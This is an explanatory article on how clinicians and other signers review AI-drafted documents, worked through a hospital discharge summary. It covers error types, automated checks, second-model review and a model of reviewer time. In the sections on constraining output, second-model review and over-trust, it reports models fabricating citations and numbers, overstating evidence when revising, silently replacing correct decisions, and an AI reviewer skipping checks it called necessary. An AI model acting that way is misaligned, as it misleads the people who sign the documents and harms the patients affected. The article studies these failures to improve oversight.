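# Human review of raw AI drafts and of constrained, verified AI output

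## Raw drafts, checked outputs and the person who signs

In medicine, law, finance and drug manufacturing, many documents take effect only after a named, qualified person has approved them. For example, a doctor signs a patient's hospital discharge letter, and a lawyer signs a court filing. This recorded approval, called the sign-off, makes the signer responsible for the document's contents. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write first drafts of many of these documents, so signers increasingly review text written by software.

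A reviewer may receive a raw draft or a checked output. A raw draft is free text from a model that no other process has checked before a person reads it. In a checked output, software has restricted the model to a fixed form or to approved sources, the text has passed automated checks, and its claims link to evidence. A claim is one statement that can be right or wrong by itself. An automated check is any test that software runs before the reviewer sees the output, with or without a language model. Many products fall in between, such as a draft with untested citations, but the distinction is still useful because raw drafts and checked outputs give the reviewer different work.

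### One discharge summary, two ways

A discharge summary is a hospital's letter telling a patient's family doctor what happened during a stay and what should happen next. In an invented example, a woman of 82 who weighs 54 kilograms has spent a week in hospital with pneumonia and heart failure. She also takes the blood thinner apixaban for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A model uses the notes from her stay to write a summary of about 40 claims.

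The record behind those claims is long. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) split the notes from 5,000 hospital stays into 2.9 million sentences, or about 580 per stay. Forty claims is also fairly few for a summary. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (Dua, Wolff and colleagues, 2026), the summaries written by two models averaged about 52 and 60 separate facts.

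Suppose the doctor receives the summary as a raw draft, a page of fluent prose that doesn't show where the apixaban dose came from. For every claim, the doctor has to find the evidence and then compare the claim with it. Doctors narrow the search by going to the medication chart for a dose and to the radiology reports for a scan, so they don't make all 23,200 possible comparisons between 40 claims and 580 sentences. A doctor who treated the patient also remembers much of the week. But for each claim, the doctor must still either search for the evidence or rely on memory. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) compare the task to finding a needle in a haystack and consider clinicians' vigilance alone not enough for it.

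Now suppose the same 40 claims arrive as a checked output, with each claim linked to its source. Clicking on the dose, for example, opens the entry in the medication chart. The doctor no longer has to search for the sources but still has 40 comparisons to make, and must also decide how far to trust the software's checks, which the raw draft didn't require. The doctor could open all 40 links or only the ones behind claims that could hurt the patient. If the software has marked 36 claims as supported, the doctor has to decide whether those still need review.

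Developers have built several systems of this sort for discharge summaries. In *Toward Complete Hospital Discharge Summarization with Abstract Meaning Representation*, Landes, Rao and colleagues (2026) explicitly link each sentence to the stretches of text it came from. *LCDS* (2025) describes another system with sentence-level attribution, and says the motive was that medical professionals struggle to verify generated text without it. The Stanford workflow in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) runs a check and then links each claim's tag to the full source note, so the doctor still has to find the right line.

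In England, Chelsea and Westminster Hospital has used an AI discharge tool since August 2025. The minutes of NHS England's *Federated Data Platform Check and Challenge Group* (2025) describe a demonstration in which the drafts came with references to clinical notes and several validation steps. Clinicians still write the passages on medication changes, what staff told the patient, and what to do if things get worse, according to the minutes of NHS England's *Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026). The reviewer needs to know which errors can remain despite these constraints and checks.

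### Five kinds of error

The 82-year-old's summary could go wrong in at least five ways, and they differ in how a reviewer might notice them.

| Error | In the summary | In the record |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Apixaban 5 mg twice a day | Apixaban 2.5 mg twice a day |
| Invention | Allergic to penicillin | No mention of any allergy |
| Unsupported citation | An ultrasound scan showed mildly reduced heart function (with a link) | The linked passage is only the request for the scan |
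| Omission | Nothing about tuberculosis | Sputum sent for tuberculosis culture, result pending |
| Bad judgement | Next blood test in three months | Spironolactone started on day 5, which calls for a potassium check within about a week |

A **contradiction** is a claim that conflicts with the record. Here, it would send the patient home on twice her dose of a blood thinner. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a real case where an AI summary listed a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe" instead of "moderate". Chung and colleagues give a subtler example, in which a model-written account of a 77-year-old man's stay gave worsening septic shock as the reason for putting him on a breathing tube, but the nursing notes gave a procedure as the reason. A doctor reading a raw draft catches such an error only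 by going to the right part of the record, whereas a checked output links the claim to a passage in the record, so the doctor can compare the two with one click. Links help more with this error than with any other, but they can still mislead. If the chart has 5 mg on the day of admission and a pharmacist's correction to 2.5 mg on day 3, a link to the earlier entry supports the wrong dose, so the doctor has to check that the passage is current as well as that it matches the claim.

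An **invention** is a claim with no basis in the record. A false penicillin allergy, for example, can lead the next doctor to avoid the best antibiotic. Inventions are hard to catch in a raw draft because the doctor has to look everywhere an allergy might be recorded, and may give up first. In a checked output, the invented allergy should have no link to the record, and the missing link warns the doctor. The doctor then decides whether the allergy is false or just unrecorded, since the patient may have mentioned it at the bedside without anyone writing it down.

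An **unsupported citation** points to a passage that doesn't say what the claim says. The request for a heart scan is a real document about the right patient and the right test, but it contains no result. The claim might still be true, with the actual report elsewhere in the record. Checked output can introduce this error, which a raw draft without citations can't contain. The doctor has to read the cited passage to see whether it supports the claim. This is hardest to judge when the passage is on the right subject but the claim goes a little further. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) calls this over-reach, and its examples include treating a diagnosis as settled when the doctor was still evaluating it, and giving a duration that the patient never gave.

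An **omission** is something the summary should contain but doesn't. A tuberculosis culture can take weeks to grow, and if the letter leaves it out, the family doctor may not know that a result is coming. Links don't help, because a missing claim has no link. Lin and colleagues explain that omissions are harder to detect than unsupported statements because there is no fixed list of claims to verify. A human or automated checker has to go through the whole record, decide which facts matter, and check whether the summary covers them. This job is the same for a raw draft and a checked output, unless the automated checks search for omissions and also give the doctor a list of possible ones to accept or dismiss. When NHS England's group saw the discharge tool in 2025, its members pressed several risks, including the loss of clinically relevant information.

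A claim may match the record and still reflect **bad judgement** about the patient. For example, a note from a patient's first day in hospital might say "repeat bloods in three months", and the summary might repeat this and link to the note. The citation supports the claim, but if a doctor started spironolactone on day 5, three months is far too long to wait, because this heart failure drug can push potassium to dangerous levels. Whether the output is a raw draft or has been checked, the doctor needs medical knowledge to see the problem, and a correct link may make the plan look more settled than it is.

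The review *Large language models in healthcare* has a similar list: intrinsic hallucination (the text contradicts its source), extrinsic hallucination (the source offers no basis for it), misattribution, and clinically consequential omission. The list leaves out bad judgement, presumably because it isn't a failure to follow the source. A list for discharge summaries has to include it because, as Dua and colleagues point out, these documents both review the stay and set out decisions that doctors make at discharge, which earlier notes may not contain. In 200 physician-written summaries, they could trace only 18.8% of the facts to the earlier notes. That figure probably understates what a complete record would support, since their database, MIMIC-III, covers intensive care and lacks notes from other wards. Still, it shows a problem with checked outputs. A rule that every claim must have a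 supporting passage either keeps discharge decisions out of the summary or pushes the model to find a passage that doesn't quite fit.

Before comparing anything, the reviewer has to work out what kind of statement each claim is. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) calls this step triage and separates it from judgment, which is the evaluation, and response, which is the action that follows. A report of fact has to be true and an inference has to be plausible, but a model writes both in the same tone. The apixaban dose and the date of the next blood test might appear in the same paragraph, although the doctor can look up the dose and can settle the date only by thinking about the patient.

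### Why a person stays at the end

Software that can compare claims with passages still shouldn't approve the result, partly for legal reasons. Tate and Yang note in *'Like drinking from a firehose'* that the law regards AI tools as property, which cannot owe duties, so people or organisations must be accountable. Who is accountable varies, and the rules differ by field. Clinicians using the NHS tool remain fully responsible for the content of the summary. The British Medical Association told Digital Health News in *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026) that it had been assured human sign-off would be the final step.

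The other reasons come from the limits of what software can check. Somebody has to judge whether the follow-up plan suits this patient, who may live alone or have trouble getting to a clinic. Software also can't catch some errors by comparing a claim with its source. If a nurse typed the wrong weight on the first day, a claim that repeats it will match the source and pass every check of support, but the doctor who has seen the patient might notice the mistake.

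These reasons support having a person who actually reviews much more strongly than having one who only signs. Naito argues that when AI systems verify other AI systems, an accountable person who bases approval on a checker nobody has verified is certifying something nobody has reviewed.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) raised the same worry about operators of automated process plants. Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave people with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, along with the job of monitoring a system that usually works. Once the system has run acceptably for a long time, operators stop monitoring it effectively. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, since people can "write down numbers without noticing what they are". Clinicians could likewise easily come to sign discharge summaries without noticing what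 is in them.

Bainbridge also argued that automation can make the hard parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts. An operator who runs a plant by hand builds a picture of its state, which they need when something goes wrong. Something similar may be true of the doctor. Searching the record for 40 pieces of evidence is tedious, but the doctor may come across the tuberculosis culture along the way. A doctor who only opens the 40 links won't see the culture, because it isn't in any of the linked passages.

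The parallel is limited because Bainbridge's operators might have had minutes or seconds to deal with a running process, whereas a doctor can put the letter down and open the record. But people overseeing the NHS tool have raised the same concern about familiarity. At the April 2026 meeting, a member from the Office of the National Data Guardian, which advises on the use of patient data, warned that clinicians might scrutinise drafts less as they got used to them. The programme team accepted this as a known risk and planned audits over time, with extra controls where review times or editing patterns suggested unsafe use.

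### Better results or faster signatures

To find out whether automated checks before review improve the final document or only speed up approval, one has to count errors at two points. A residual error is one still present after the automated checks, and an escaped error is one still present after the reviewer signs. The catch rate is the share of the errors present that a checker or reviewer finds.

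Suppose a batch of summaries contains ten errors. A doctor who reviews the raw drafts catches 70% of them, finding seven and missing three. Now suppose software finds and fixes six of the ten first, leaving four. If the doctor still catches 70% of what remains, about one error gets through, so checking first has made the summaries safer. If the doctor has become less careful after weeks of clean summaries and finds only one of the four, three get through, the same number as before, and the hospital has only saved time. If the doctor finds none, all four get through, and reviewing the raw drafts would have been safer.

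The four residual errors are the ones the software missed, so there is also no reason to expect them to be a fair sample of the original ten. The software has probably caught a wrong dose with a clear entry in the chart, but it may well have missed the pending culture and the three-month blood test. A doctor who reads as attentively as ever could therefore have a lower catch rate simply because the remaining errors are harder to find.

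## How AI output is constrained and checked before a person sees it

Which errors reach a reviewer depends on which checks software has already run. Deterministic checks apply a fixed rule, such as whether a quotation appears word for word in the record, and always return the same result for the same text. They can be completely reliable about a narrow question. Model-based checks use a language model, or a smaller classifier trained for the job, to judge questions of meaning, such as whether a passage supports a claim. These checks make mistakes, so somebody has to measure how often.

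For the discharge summary, a full pipeline would first limit what the model can read and write. Software would then check that the cited entries exist and support the claims, that the numbers are correct, and that the summary follows clinical rules. A second model might review the result, and the system would repair, remove or mark any claim that failed. Products differ in how many of these steps they include.

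### Limiting what the model can write

In the first step, the model receives a task and a set of approved documents, such as the notes from one hospital stay, and writes a draft that should use only those documents. Developers can enforce this limit in software by rejecting any citation to a document outside the set, or simply instruct the model to follow it.

An instruction alone can greatly reduce fabricated citations. In *Paper Pilot*, Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026) gave two OpenAI models four real papers and asked for a literature review on six subtopics, with at least one citation for each. None of the papers covered the last two subtopics, so the models couldn't meet the request honestly. When GPT-5.2 was free to cite anything, it fabricated 34 of its 135 citations (25.2%). Seven pointed to papers that don't exist, and the other 27 attached the wrong author or year to a real paper's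 identifier. When the instructions limited GPT-5.2 to the four papers, it fabricated none of its 60 citations. The weaker GPT-4o mini fabricated no citations in either condition, but without the limit it covered every unsupported subtopic in confident prose with no citation. A rule requiring a source for each claim would have caught this.

If software enforces the list, the reviewer can trust that every citation leads to an approved document. The model can still misread that document, or cite it for something the model learned in training. The list also doesn't prevent errors that come from the approved documents themselves, such as the mistyped weight in the chart.

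Developers can also restrict the form of the output with a schema, a fixed list of fields with rules for what each may contain. The model fills in the drug, dose, unit, frequency and source, and software rejects any record with a missing or badly formed entry. This check guarantees only the form of the record, so a dose of 5 mg twice a day would pass even if the patient should get 2.5 mg.

AI output can follow a required format and still be wrong. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026), two small open-weight models reviewed another model's decisions. They had to answer in a fixed format, giving the relevant figures and choosing to keep, replace or escalate each decision. All 288 answers fitted the format and copied the figures correctly, but one of the models, Mistral Small, replaced all 48 of the correct decisions it reviewed with worse ones. Neither model escalated any decisions.

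Required fields also push a model to supply an answer, much as the demand for citations did in the Paper Pilot test. A model that has to fill in "allergies" may invent one, so a schema should accept "not recorded".

Under a tighter constraint, the model attaches an exact quotation to each claim, and software searches the source for it. Alternatively, the model writes a placeholder, called a symbolic reference, such as "current apixaban dose", and software fills in the value from the medication chart. The model then cannot mistype the number, but it can still choose the wrong field, and the chart entry may be out of date.

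Most current models can quote accurately. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 222 synthetic clinical questions to fourteen models, which had to answer from four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes and quote their evidence. The string check allowed small formatting differences and an ellipsis in the middle of a quote. Eleven models attached a verified quote to more than 90% of their claims. The other three were small models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, where only 69.0% of quotes passed the check.

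### Checking that the source exists

An existence test checks whether a cited source exists. *Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a deterministic version in PaperClaw, a system that runs research projects and writes them up. Its validator looks up every bibliography entry by identifier in one scholarly index and by title in another, then labels it verified, mismatch, not found or unknown. "Not found" points to an invented work, and "mismatch" to details that belong to a different one. "Unknown" presumably covers entries that the indexes can't settle. Only validated entries go to the model that writes the paper.

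The mismatch label is useful because an invented citation can have a working identifier. In the Paper Pilot test, GPT-5.2 cited "Kwiatkowska et al., 2011" with the identifier of an unrelated bioinformatics paper, so a check that only tested whether the link worked would have passed it.

Ye and colleagues evaluated the quality of PaperClaw's finished papers but did not measure its validator's error rate. They report that they checked their own bibliography the same way, yet the caption of a table comparing research systems has a question mark in place of a citation. In LaTeX, the typesetting system they used, this usually means that the bibliography has no matching entry. A validator checks the entries already in the bibliography, so it would not detect a missing one.

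Existence tests are easy to run and catch fabricated citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3–13% of the web addresses that commercial models and research agents cite are fabricated. But an existence test would pass the request for a heart scan in the discharge summary, because the document exists.

### Checking that the passage supports the claim

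A support test compares a claim with its cited passage and returns a verdict, such as supported, partly supported or unsupported. Some systems use an entailment model, a small classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another. Others use a general language model. Both kinds of model can make mistakes, so the verdicts are only as reliable as the checker's measured accuracy.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026), which gives research agents unsolved biomedical questions, shows why the step is necessary. Almost every citation the agents gave existed, but a model judge found that 15.9% of 4,649 real citations didn't support their claims. The judge read only titles and abstracts, so it may have rejected some claims that the full papers support.

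Accurate quotations often don't fully support the claims they are attached to. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 attached verified quotes to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1%. The best models reached 72–78%. Nearly all the remaining claims were partly supported. For example, one claim recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the quote covered only the aspirin and the dose, not the week. Other claims overstated the strength of a recommendation or extended it to a wider group of patients.

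A judge model searched the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read and found full support for most of the 63% of claims that its quotes had not fully supported, bringing the total to 85.1%. Claude Opus 5 therefore often had the evidence but quoted too little of it. A doctor who sees only the quote still can't confirm the claim. The setting was also favourable, because GPT-4o mini wrote the questions from the guidelines, so the guidelines should contain the answers.

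Research agents, which search the web and write long cited reports, also often cite relevant pages that don't support their claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and over 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the cited facts. More searching lowered the share of supported facts, which fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 as the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150.

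The best-known error rates for legal AI come from a 2024 Stanford study, which found incorrect answers more than 17% of the time from some legal research tools and more than 34% from another. Those tools ran on models several generations behind today's. More recently, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, had three models answer questions about contracts and cite the sentences behind each answer. When they gave a model only those sentences and asked again, it reached the same answer in 55–71% of cases. These models were also older ones, such as GPT-4o, and the test covered contracts rather than case law, so neither result is a good guide to the legal tools on sale in late 2026.

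All the support rates depend on who does the checking. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight model judges using the evaluation method from the research-agent study. They took a report with 624 pairs of claim and citation, planted errors in about 60% of the claims, and had a person review the correct labels. The judges rejected about 86% of the subtlest kinds of planted error and nearly all reversed statements, but they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the good citations. No judge was a statistically clear winner on support, although their prices varied 49-fold.

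That strictness probably makes the research agents look worse than they are. Suppose 75% of an agent's citations support their claims, and the judge accepts 70% of those and 5% of the rest. The measured support rate would be about 54%, which is also the score Claude Opus 4.6 received. The true correction is uncertain because the judges' error rates come from a single artificial report.

In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five checkers on the same answers from research agents. The share of citations found to be unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the checker. The checkers also differed greatly in strictness on 208 scientific claims that people had labelled.

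| Checker | Supported claims it accepted | Unsupported claims it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to check citations | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's own citation check | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS, a general evaluation tool | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa, an entailment model | 25% | 97% |

A hospital that used the entailment model at this setting would warn its doctors about three quarters of the supported claims. AttrScore-3B would miss nearly half of the unsupported ones. Most of this difference comes from the threshold each checker uses. When Goo and colleagues adjusted the thresholds so that three of the checkers caught the same share of unsupported claims, those three performed about equally well. A vendor's figure for unsupported citations therefore means little unless the vendor names the checker and its threshold.

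The same researchers propose setting the threshold using citations that people have labelled unsupported. They sort these citations by the checker's score, from least to most apparent support. With 99 such citations and a target catch rate of 90%, the threshold is the 90th score, and the system flags every new citation at or below it. A new unsupported citation is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 positions in that ranking, so the system catches it with a probability of at least 90%. This holds even if the checker is inaccurate, although a poor checker will flag many good citations as well. It no longer holds if new errors differ from the labelled ones, for example if the hospital's real errors are subtler.

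### Finding the passages an answer rests on

Support tests usually start from a passage that the drafting model picked, and models often pick badly. BLIP, the method from the contracts study, instead takes a model's answer to a question about a document and cuts the document down to a smaller part that still produces the same answer from the same model. It then removes sentences from that part until removing any one more would change the answer. The remaining text was typically 3–11% of the document, and finding it cost slightly more than asking the original question.

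Across five sets of documents, the sentences that GPT-4o named as its evidence reproduced its answer 74% of the time on average. BLIP's sentences always reproduce the answer, because the method keeps only sets that pass this check. The check can be wrong, however, since another model often has to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. In tests of that judgement, models were right about 94% of the time.

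BLIP finds what an answer depends on, whether the answer is right or wrong. If a model took the 5 mg dose of apixaban from the entry on the day of admission, BLIP would return that entry but not the pharmacist's correction from day 3, because the wrong answer doesn't depend on the correction. A doctor might notice the date and look for a later entry.

In a user study, eight participants rated passages retrieved for questions about police reports, legal documents, scientific papers and financial documents. They rated the usefulness of BLIP's passages at 4.75 out of 5 on average, against 3.1 for passages from an ordinary similarity search. They also judged that BLIP's passages had the right amount of information 82% of the time, against about 21% for the search. One passage named the "reporting officer" as the officer involved in a use of force, but left it unclear whether he had used force.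 The study didn't count how many wrong answers people caught, so it is better evidence that people like these passages than that they review better with them.

### Checking arithmetic and rules

Arithmetic and rule checks test the values in an output against the data or rules that apply to them, and return a pass or a specific failure. They are deterministic, so a fluent explanation doesn't change the result. In PaperClaw, for example, software compiles each paper, checks the page limit, looks for undefined citations and missing figures, and confirms that the required parts are there. The system revises the paper until it passes.

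Checking reported results is harder, but software can do some of it. In a preliminary test with made-up data, Jha and colleagues asked language models for findings that the data couldn't provide, such as a significance level or a running time. Without restrictions, GPT-4o mini invented a number in all 60 cases and GPT-5.2 in 22 of 30. The researchers' script found these by comparing every number in the text with the supplied values and the results of simple calculations from them. This kind of check can miss a number that matches a value in the data but describes the wrong thing.

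Clinical rules can catch errors that a support test would miss. For atrial fibrillation, the standard labelling for apixaban calls for 2.5 mg twice a day if the patient meets two of three conditions: an age of at least 80, a weight of 60 kg or less, and a raised creatinine level, a sign of reduced kidney function. The woman in the example is 82 and weighs 54 kg, so software could flag the 5 mg dose even if a chart entry supported it. But if the nurse had typed 64 kg, the software would count only one condition and might let the higher dose through. A rule requiring a potassium check within a week of every new spironolactone prescription would also catch the three-month blood test. But someone has to think of such a rule in advance, and for most clinical decisions nobody can write one that fits every patient.

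### Asking a second model to review

A second model can review the whole draft, with or without its sources, and return comments, a verdict or a corrected version. It may miss an error, flag a correct claim, or replace correct text with an error.

AI models can miss most errors when asked for a general review. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 conference papers and had two open-weight models review them. The models found 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary prompt, and 22.2% when also told to cross-check numbers, figures and references. With the ordinary prompt, neither model found any of the trends whose direction Alharbi had reversed. One also missed nearly every case where a number in the abstract or introduction conflicted with the results, an error that a simple script could often find. Both models are well behind the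 best of late 2026, which would probably catch more.

AI review seems to work better when the model is asked about one claim and one source at a time instead of being given the full document. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), six AI systems judged whether earlier papers had already studied a research question. Independent checks found that 26 of their 38 claims of a close match were wrong. When the systems rechecked their own claims, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept 9 of the 12 right ones, though these numbers are small.

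A reviewing model that can make changes can do harm. In another of Ali's experiments, two small models each reviewed 96 correct decisions and changed 85 of them for the worse. A similar mistake in the discharge summary would be to change a correct 2.5 mg dose of apixaban to 5 mg because 5 mg is the usual dose. Ali then allowed a change only if software could confirm that the original broke a stated rule and the replacement didn't. All 96 correct decisions survived, but the restriction also blocked improvements to decisions that broke no rule but weren't the best available. The restriction still seems worthwhile for a signed medical document, where a silent new error is worse than a missed improvement.

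The second model may also share the first one's mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on medical image questions and found that they accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even with the source hidden. Better drafting models don't solve this. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), stronger models made fewer surface errors such as self-contradictions, but checkers more often missed their remaining mistakes because those were coherent.

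Choosing a model from another company helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer, and also between models that are individually accurate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out what the overlap means for a pair of checkers. If they accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims they see, and their errors have correlation ρ, then the share of false claims that both accept is

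p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If one checker accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, only 0.5% would get past both if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.25, about what the researchers measured for models' written answers, about 2.1% would, roughly four times as many. The second checker is still worth having, but it removes fewer errors than multiplying the two rates would suggest.

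Gorbett and colleagues then compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families, using small classifiers that read the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, mixing families cut the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, mixing families raised it from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of each checker mattered more than its family. Adding more models runs into the same limit. The researchers cite Kohli's finding that a panel of nine leading model judges provides about as much information as two independent votes.

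### Leaving a gap when support is missing

When a claim fails its checks, the system can look for a better source, delete the claim, or leave a marked gap for the reviewer. Unlike a deletion, a marked gap shows the doctor where evidence is missing. In the Paper Pilot test, the restricted models left a placeholder for 88 of the 90 subtopics that had no source, while the same models never left one without the restriction.

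Models can lose this habit under pressure. In a follow-up message, Jha and colleagues told the models that the editor wouldn't accept placeholders and wanted real citations. GPT-4o mini gave in on 26 of 36 subtopics and GPT-5.2 on 2 of 24. A false permission hidden among the supplied papers had no effect on either model. A hurried doctor who tells the system to "just complete the letter" applies similar pressure, so it is safer to enforce the rule in software that the user's instructions can't override.

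Editing can also undo earlier checks. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found that 68% of the reports one research agent produced after reflecting on its own draft had no citations. When the Paper Pilot researchers asked models to make approved paragraphs more compelling, the models overstated the findings or dropped cautious wording in all 45 revisions, and in 28 of 45 even when told to preserve the evidence. The checks therefore have to run again after every change to the text, including the reviewer's.

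### Which errors remain

Omissions and bad judgement mostly get past the checks, because most checks only compare claims in the output with their sources. Models are also poor at noticing omissions unaided. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted flaws in chains of reasoning and found that omissions were harder for both people and models to detect than contradictions or invented claims. A required field for pending results would help with the tuberculosis culture, but, as with the potassium rule, somebody has to foresee the problem first.

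The table gives a rough judgement, based on the evidence above, of how much of each kind of error a check can stop. These are not measured catch rates.

| Check | Type | Contradiction | Invention | Unsupported citation | Omission | Bad judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved sources only | Deterministic if software enforces it | None | Some | None | None | None |
| Fixed fields and schemas | Deterministic | Few | Few | None | Some, if a field requires the item | None |
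| Verified quotes or values filled in by software | Deterministic | Some | Some | Few | None | None |
| Source exists | Deterministic | None | Some, if the source is invented | None | None | None |
| Passage supports the claim | Model-based | Most, if the passage is current | Most | Most | None | None |
| Arithmetic and rules | Deterministic | Some | Some, mainly numbers | None | Some, if a rule requires the item | Some, if a rule covers the case |
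| Second model | Model-based | Some | Some | Some | Few | Few |
| Marked gap when support is missing | Either | None | Some | Some | Few | None |

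## How much reviewer time each kind of output takes

Once the automated checks have run, the reviewer has to decide how long to look for remaining errors. Reviewers find more errors the longer they read, but they tend to find fewer with each extra minute. When to stop depends on how often the output is wrong, how hard its errors are to find, and how much harm an error would do after sign-off.

### When to stop looking

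Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, turns this decision into a small mathematical model. It borrows from search theory, which the mathematician Bernard Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy. Koopman worked out how the chance of finding a hidden target grows with the time spent looking. In Lijo's version, the target is an error in a draft, and the model has four quantities:

- q is the error rate, the share of drafts that contain an error that matters.
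- k is the average time a reviewer takes to find an error that is there.
- R is the time it takes to repair an error the reviewer has found.
- c is the time an escaped error costs later, no matter who has to deal with it.

If the reviewer looks steadily and has no idea where the error is, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/k). With k at 5 minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in 5 minutes, 86% in 10 and 95% in 15.

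After V minutes of checking, the chance that the next minute turns up an error is about (q/k)e^(−V/k). Finding one saves c − R minutes, because a quick repair replaces a larger cost later. Another minute is worth spending as long as the chance multiplied by the saving comes to more than one minute. Setting the product equal to one and solving for V gives the best checking time:

V = k ln(q/q*), where q* = k/(c − R).

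If the error rate is below q*, checking is not worth the effort. If it is above q*, the reviewer checks until the share of drafts with an undetected error falls to q*. The final share is therefore q* for any starting error rate above q*.

Lijo's example sets k at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, so an escaped error takes ten hours to undo. This makes q* equal to 5/590, or about 0.85%. The table applies the formula to five kinds of output.

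| Output | Error rate (q) | Time to find an error (k) | Best checking time | Catch rate | Drafts with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw draft | 10% | 5 min | 12.3 min | 92% | 0.85% |
| Fewer errors | 2% | 5 min | 4.3 min | 58% | 0.85% |
| Easier to check | 10% | 2.5 min | 7.9 min | 96% | 0.42% |
| Fewer errors and easier to check | 2% | 2.5 min | 3.9 min | 79% | 0.42% |
| Fewer errors, but harder to find | 2% | 10 min | 1.7 min | 15% | 1.69% |

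Cutting the error rate from 10% to 2% saves the reviewer eight minutes, but just as many errors escape. The catch rate drops from 92% to 58% because it makes sense to stop sooner, even though the reviewer is as attentive as before. Halving k, the time it takes to find an error, saves only about four and a half minutes but also halves the number of errors that escape. When the error rate is close to q*, easier checking can even lengthen the review. At an error rate of 1%, halving k raises the best checking time from 0.8 to 2.1 minutes, because it becomes worth looking for errors that previously took too long to find.

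A checked output should have fewer errors and be easier to review, but many of the errors that automated checks miss are omissions and bad judgements. If those take ten minutes to find, as in the last row of the table, the reviewer would do best to spend under two minutes on the output, and twice as many errors would go uncaught as with the raw draft.

Lijo still counts this as an improvement because the expected total for checking, repairs and later damage falls from 18.3 to 11.9 minutes per document. In a hospital, however, the doctor would save time while patients were exposed to the extra errors.

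### What the model assumes

The formula assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that a repaired draft is correct, and that the reviewer raises no false alarms. It also assumes that the reviewer knows the true error rate, cares about the later consequences even when someone else bears them, and reads for the planned time instead of stopping at the first error.

If the reviewer stops at the first error, Lijo finds that the escape rate falls only slowly as errors become more common, from 0.84% when 2% of drafts have an error to 0.60% when 30% do. But the formula no longer holds if errors become easier or harder to find as the search goes on. A sensible doctor would start with the riskiest claims, and so would probably find most serious errors early.

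A discharge summary doesn't fit the first assumption, because its 40 claims may contain several errors that differ in both k and c. Raising c from 600 to 6,000 minutes per escaped error would increase the best checking time for the raw draft from 12.3 to 23.9 minutes and lower the escape rate to 0.08%. Harm to a patient is also hard to express in minutes. The model is therefore more useful for comparing outputs than for setting a number of minutes per letter.

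### Trusting a draft too much

A reviewer who overestimates a draft's quality will stop checking too early. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error but the reviewer believes that only 1% do. The formula then gives 0.8 minutes of checking instead of 12.3, and 8.5% of drafts still contain an error after review instead of 0.85%. The reviewer appears to save about 12 minutes per draft, partly because unnoticed errors don't get repaired. Once the later damage is included, the total per draft is 33.5 minutes higher than with proper checking.

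In general, a reviewer who thinks errors are m times rarer than they are, but still checks a little, loses k(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate by the same factor loses less time. In this example, a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses about 7 minutes per draft.

A hospital that wanted to stop checking altogether would have to show that the error rate was below q*, which is 0.85% here. To be 95% confident of that, it would have to audit 352 drafts in a row without finding an error, because a run that long would be free of errors about 5% of the time if the rate were exactly 0.85%. With c at 6,000 minutes, the number rises to about 3,600. The result would apply only to the type of document audited, and presumably only to the version of the model that wrote the drafts.

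Lijo tested the effect of over-trust on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It received short briefs with nine figures from company filings and could look up each figure. It was told that each lookup counted as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. When 30% of the briefs had a wrong figure and the reviewer knew this, it missed no errors. When it was told the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. Telling it to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model wrote that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

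The model differed from the formula in that it nearly always checked either everything or nothing, and it switched between the two when the stated error rate rose from 2% to 5%. The experiment tested one AI model whose instructions stated its costs, so it can't show how people would behave.

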